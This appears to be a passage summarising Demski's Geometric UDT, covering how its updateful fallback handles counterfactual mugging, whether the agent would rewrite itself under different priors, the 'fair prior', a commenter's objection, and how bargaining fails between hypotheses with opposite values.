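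Geometric UDT's updateful fallback changes this, because in ordinary counterfactual mugging the fallback is to refuse. If heads and tails bargain as separate hypotheses, paying makes the outcome under heads worse than the fallback, and no concession under tails can offset that, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both outcomes of a fair coin, paying gains $45 on average, so the agent pays. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how its designers divide the prior into hypotheses. Demski suggests also weighting each hypothesis by its probability, which reduces this dependence.

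Whether Geometric UDT tiles depends on which prior the agent uses to judge rewrites. If that prior gives puppies and rainbows equal probability, always making rainbows is worth 100 and the bargain only 95, so the agent would strictly prefer to rewrite itself. But Demski notes that the bargain's outcome is a best policy under another prior, which he calls the fair prior. In this example, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, and an agent that used it to judge rewrites would not strictly prefer to rewrite itself.

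However, all four policies are worth the same under that prior, about 94.7, so an agent that kept only the fair prior and forgot the bargain might choose to make rainbows everywhere. To continue respecting both hypotheses, it would also have to keep the rule that broke the tie.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that always making rainbows was the right answer, because if both sets of values care equally about both worlds, it doesn't matter which world is real, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that this would be correct if people had half-and-half preferences. But if they have one true set of values and don't yet know which, he thinks they should avoid a policy that could ignore it completely. He argues that they know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. This is true only if it is compared with the updateful fallback and the two don't tie.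 People who turn out to value rainbows get 100 from the bargain, but would have got 200 from the commenter's policy.

Demski also points out that the bargain can fail. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, no policy is better than the fallback under both, so the product of gains is never above zero. The agent is then indifferent between the fallback and policies that would be better under every other hypothesis. A very broad prior would contain an opposite for every set of values, so any policy that was better than the fallback under one hypothesis would be worse under another. He suggests that the agent might instead bargain only among a coalition of hypotheses chosen to almost certainly include human values.
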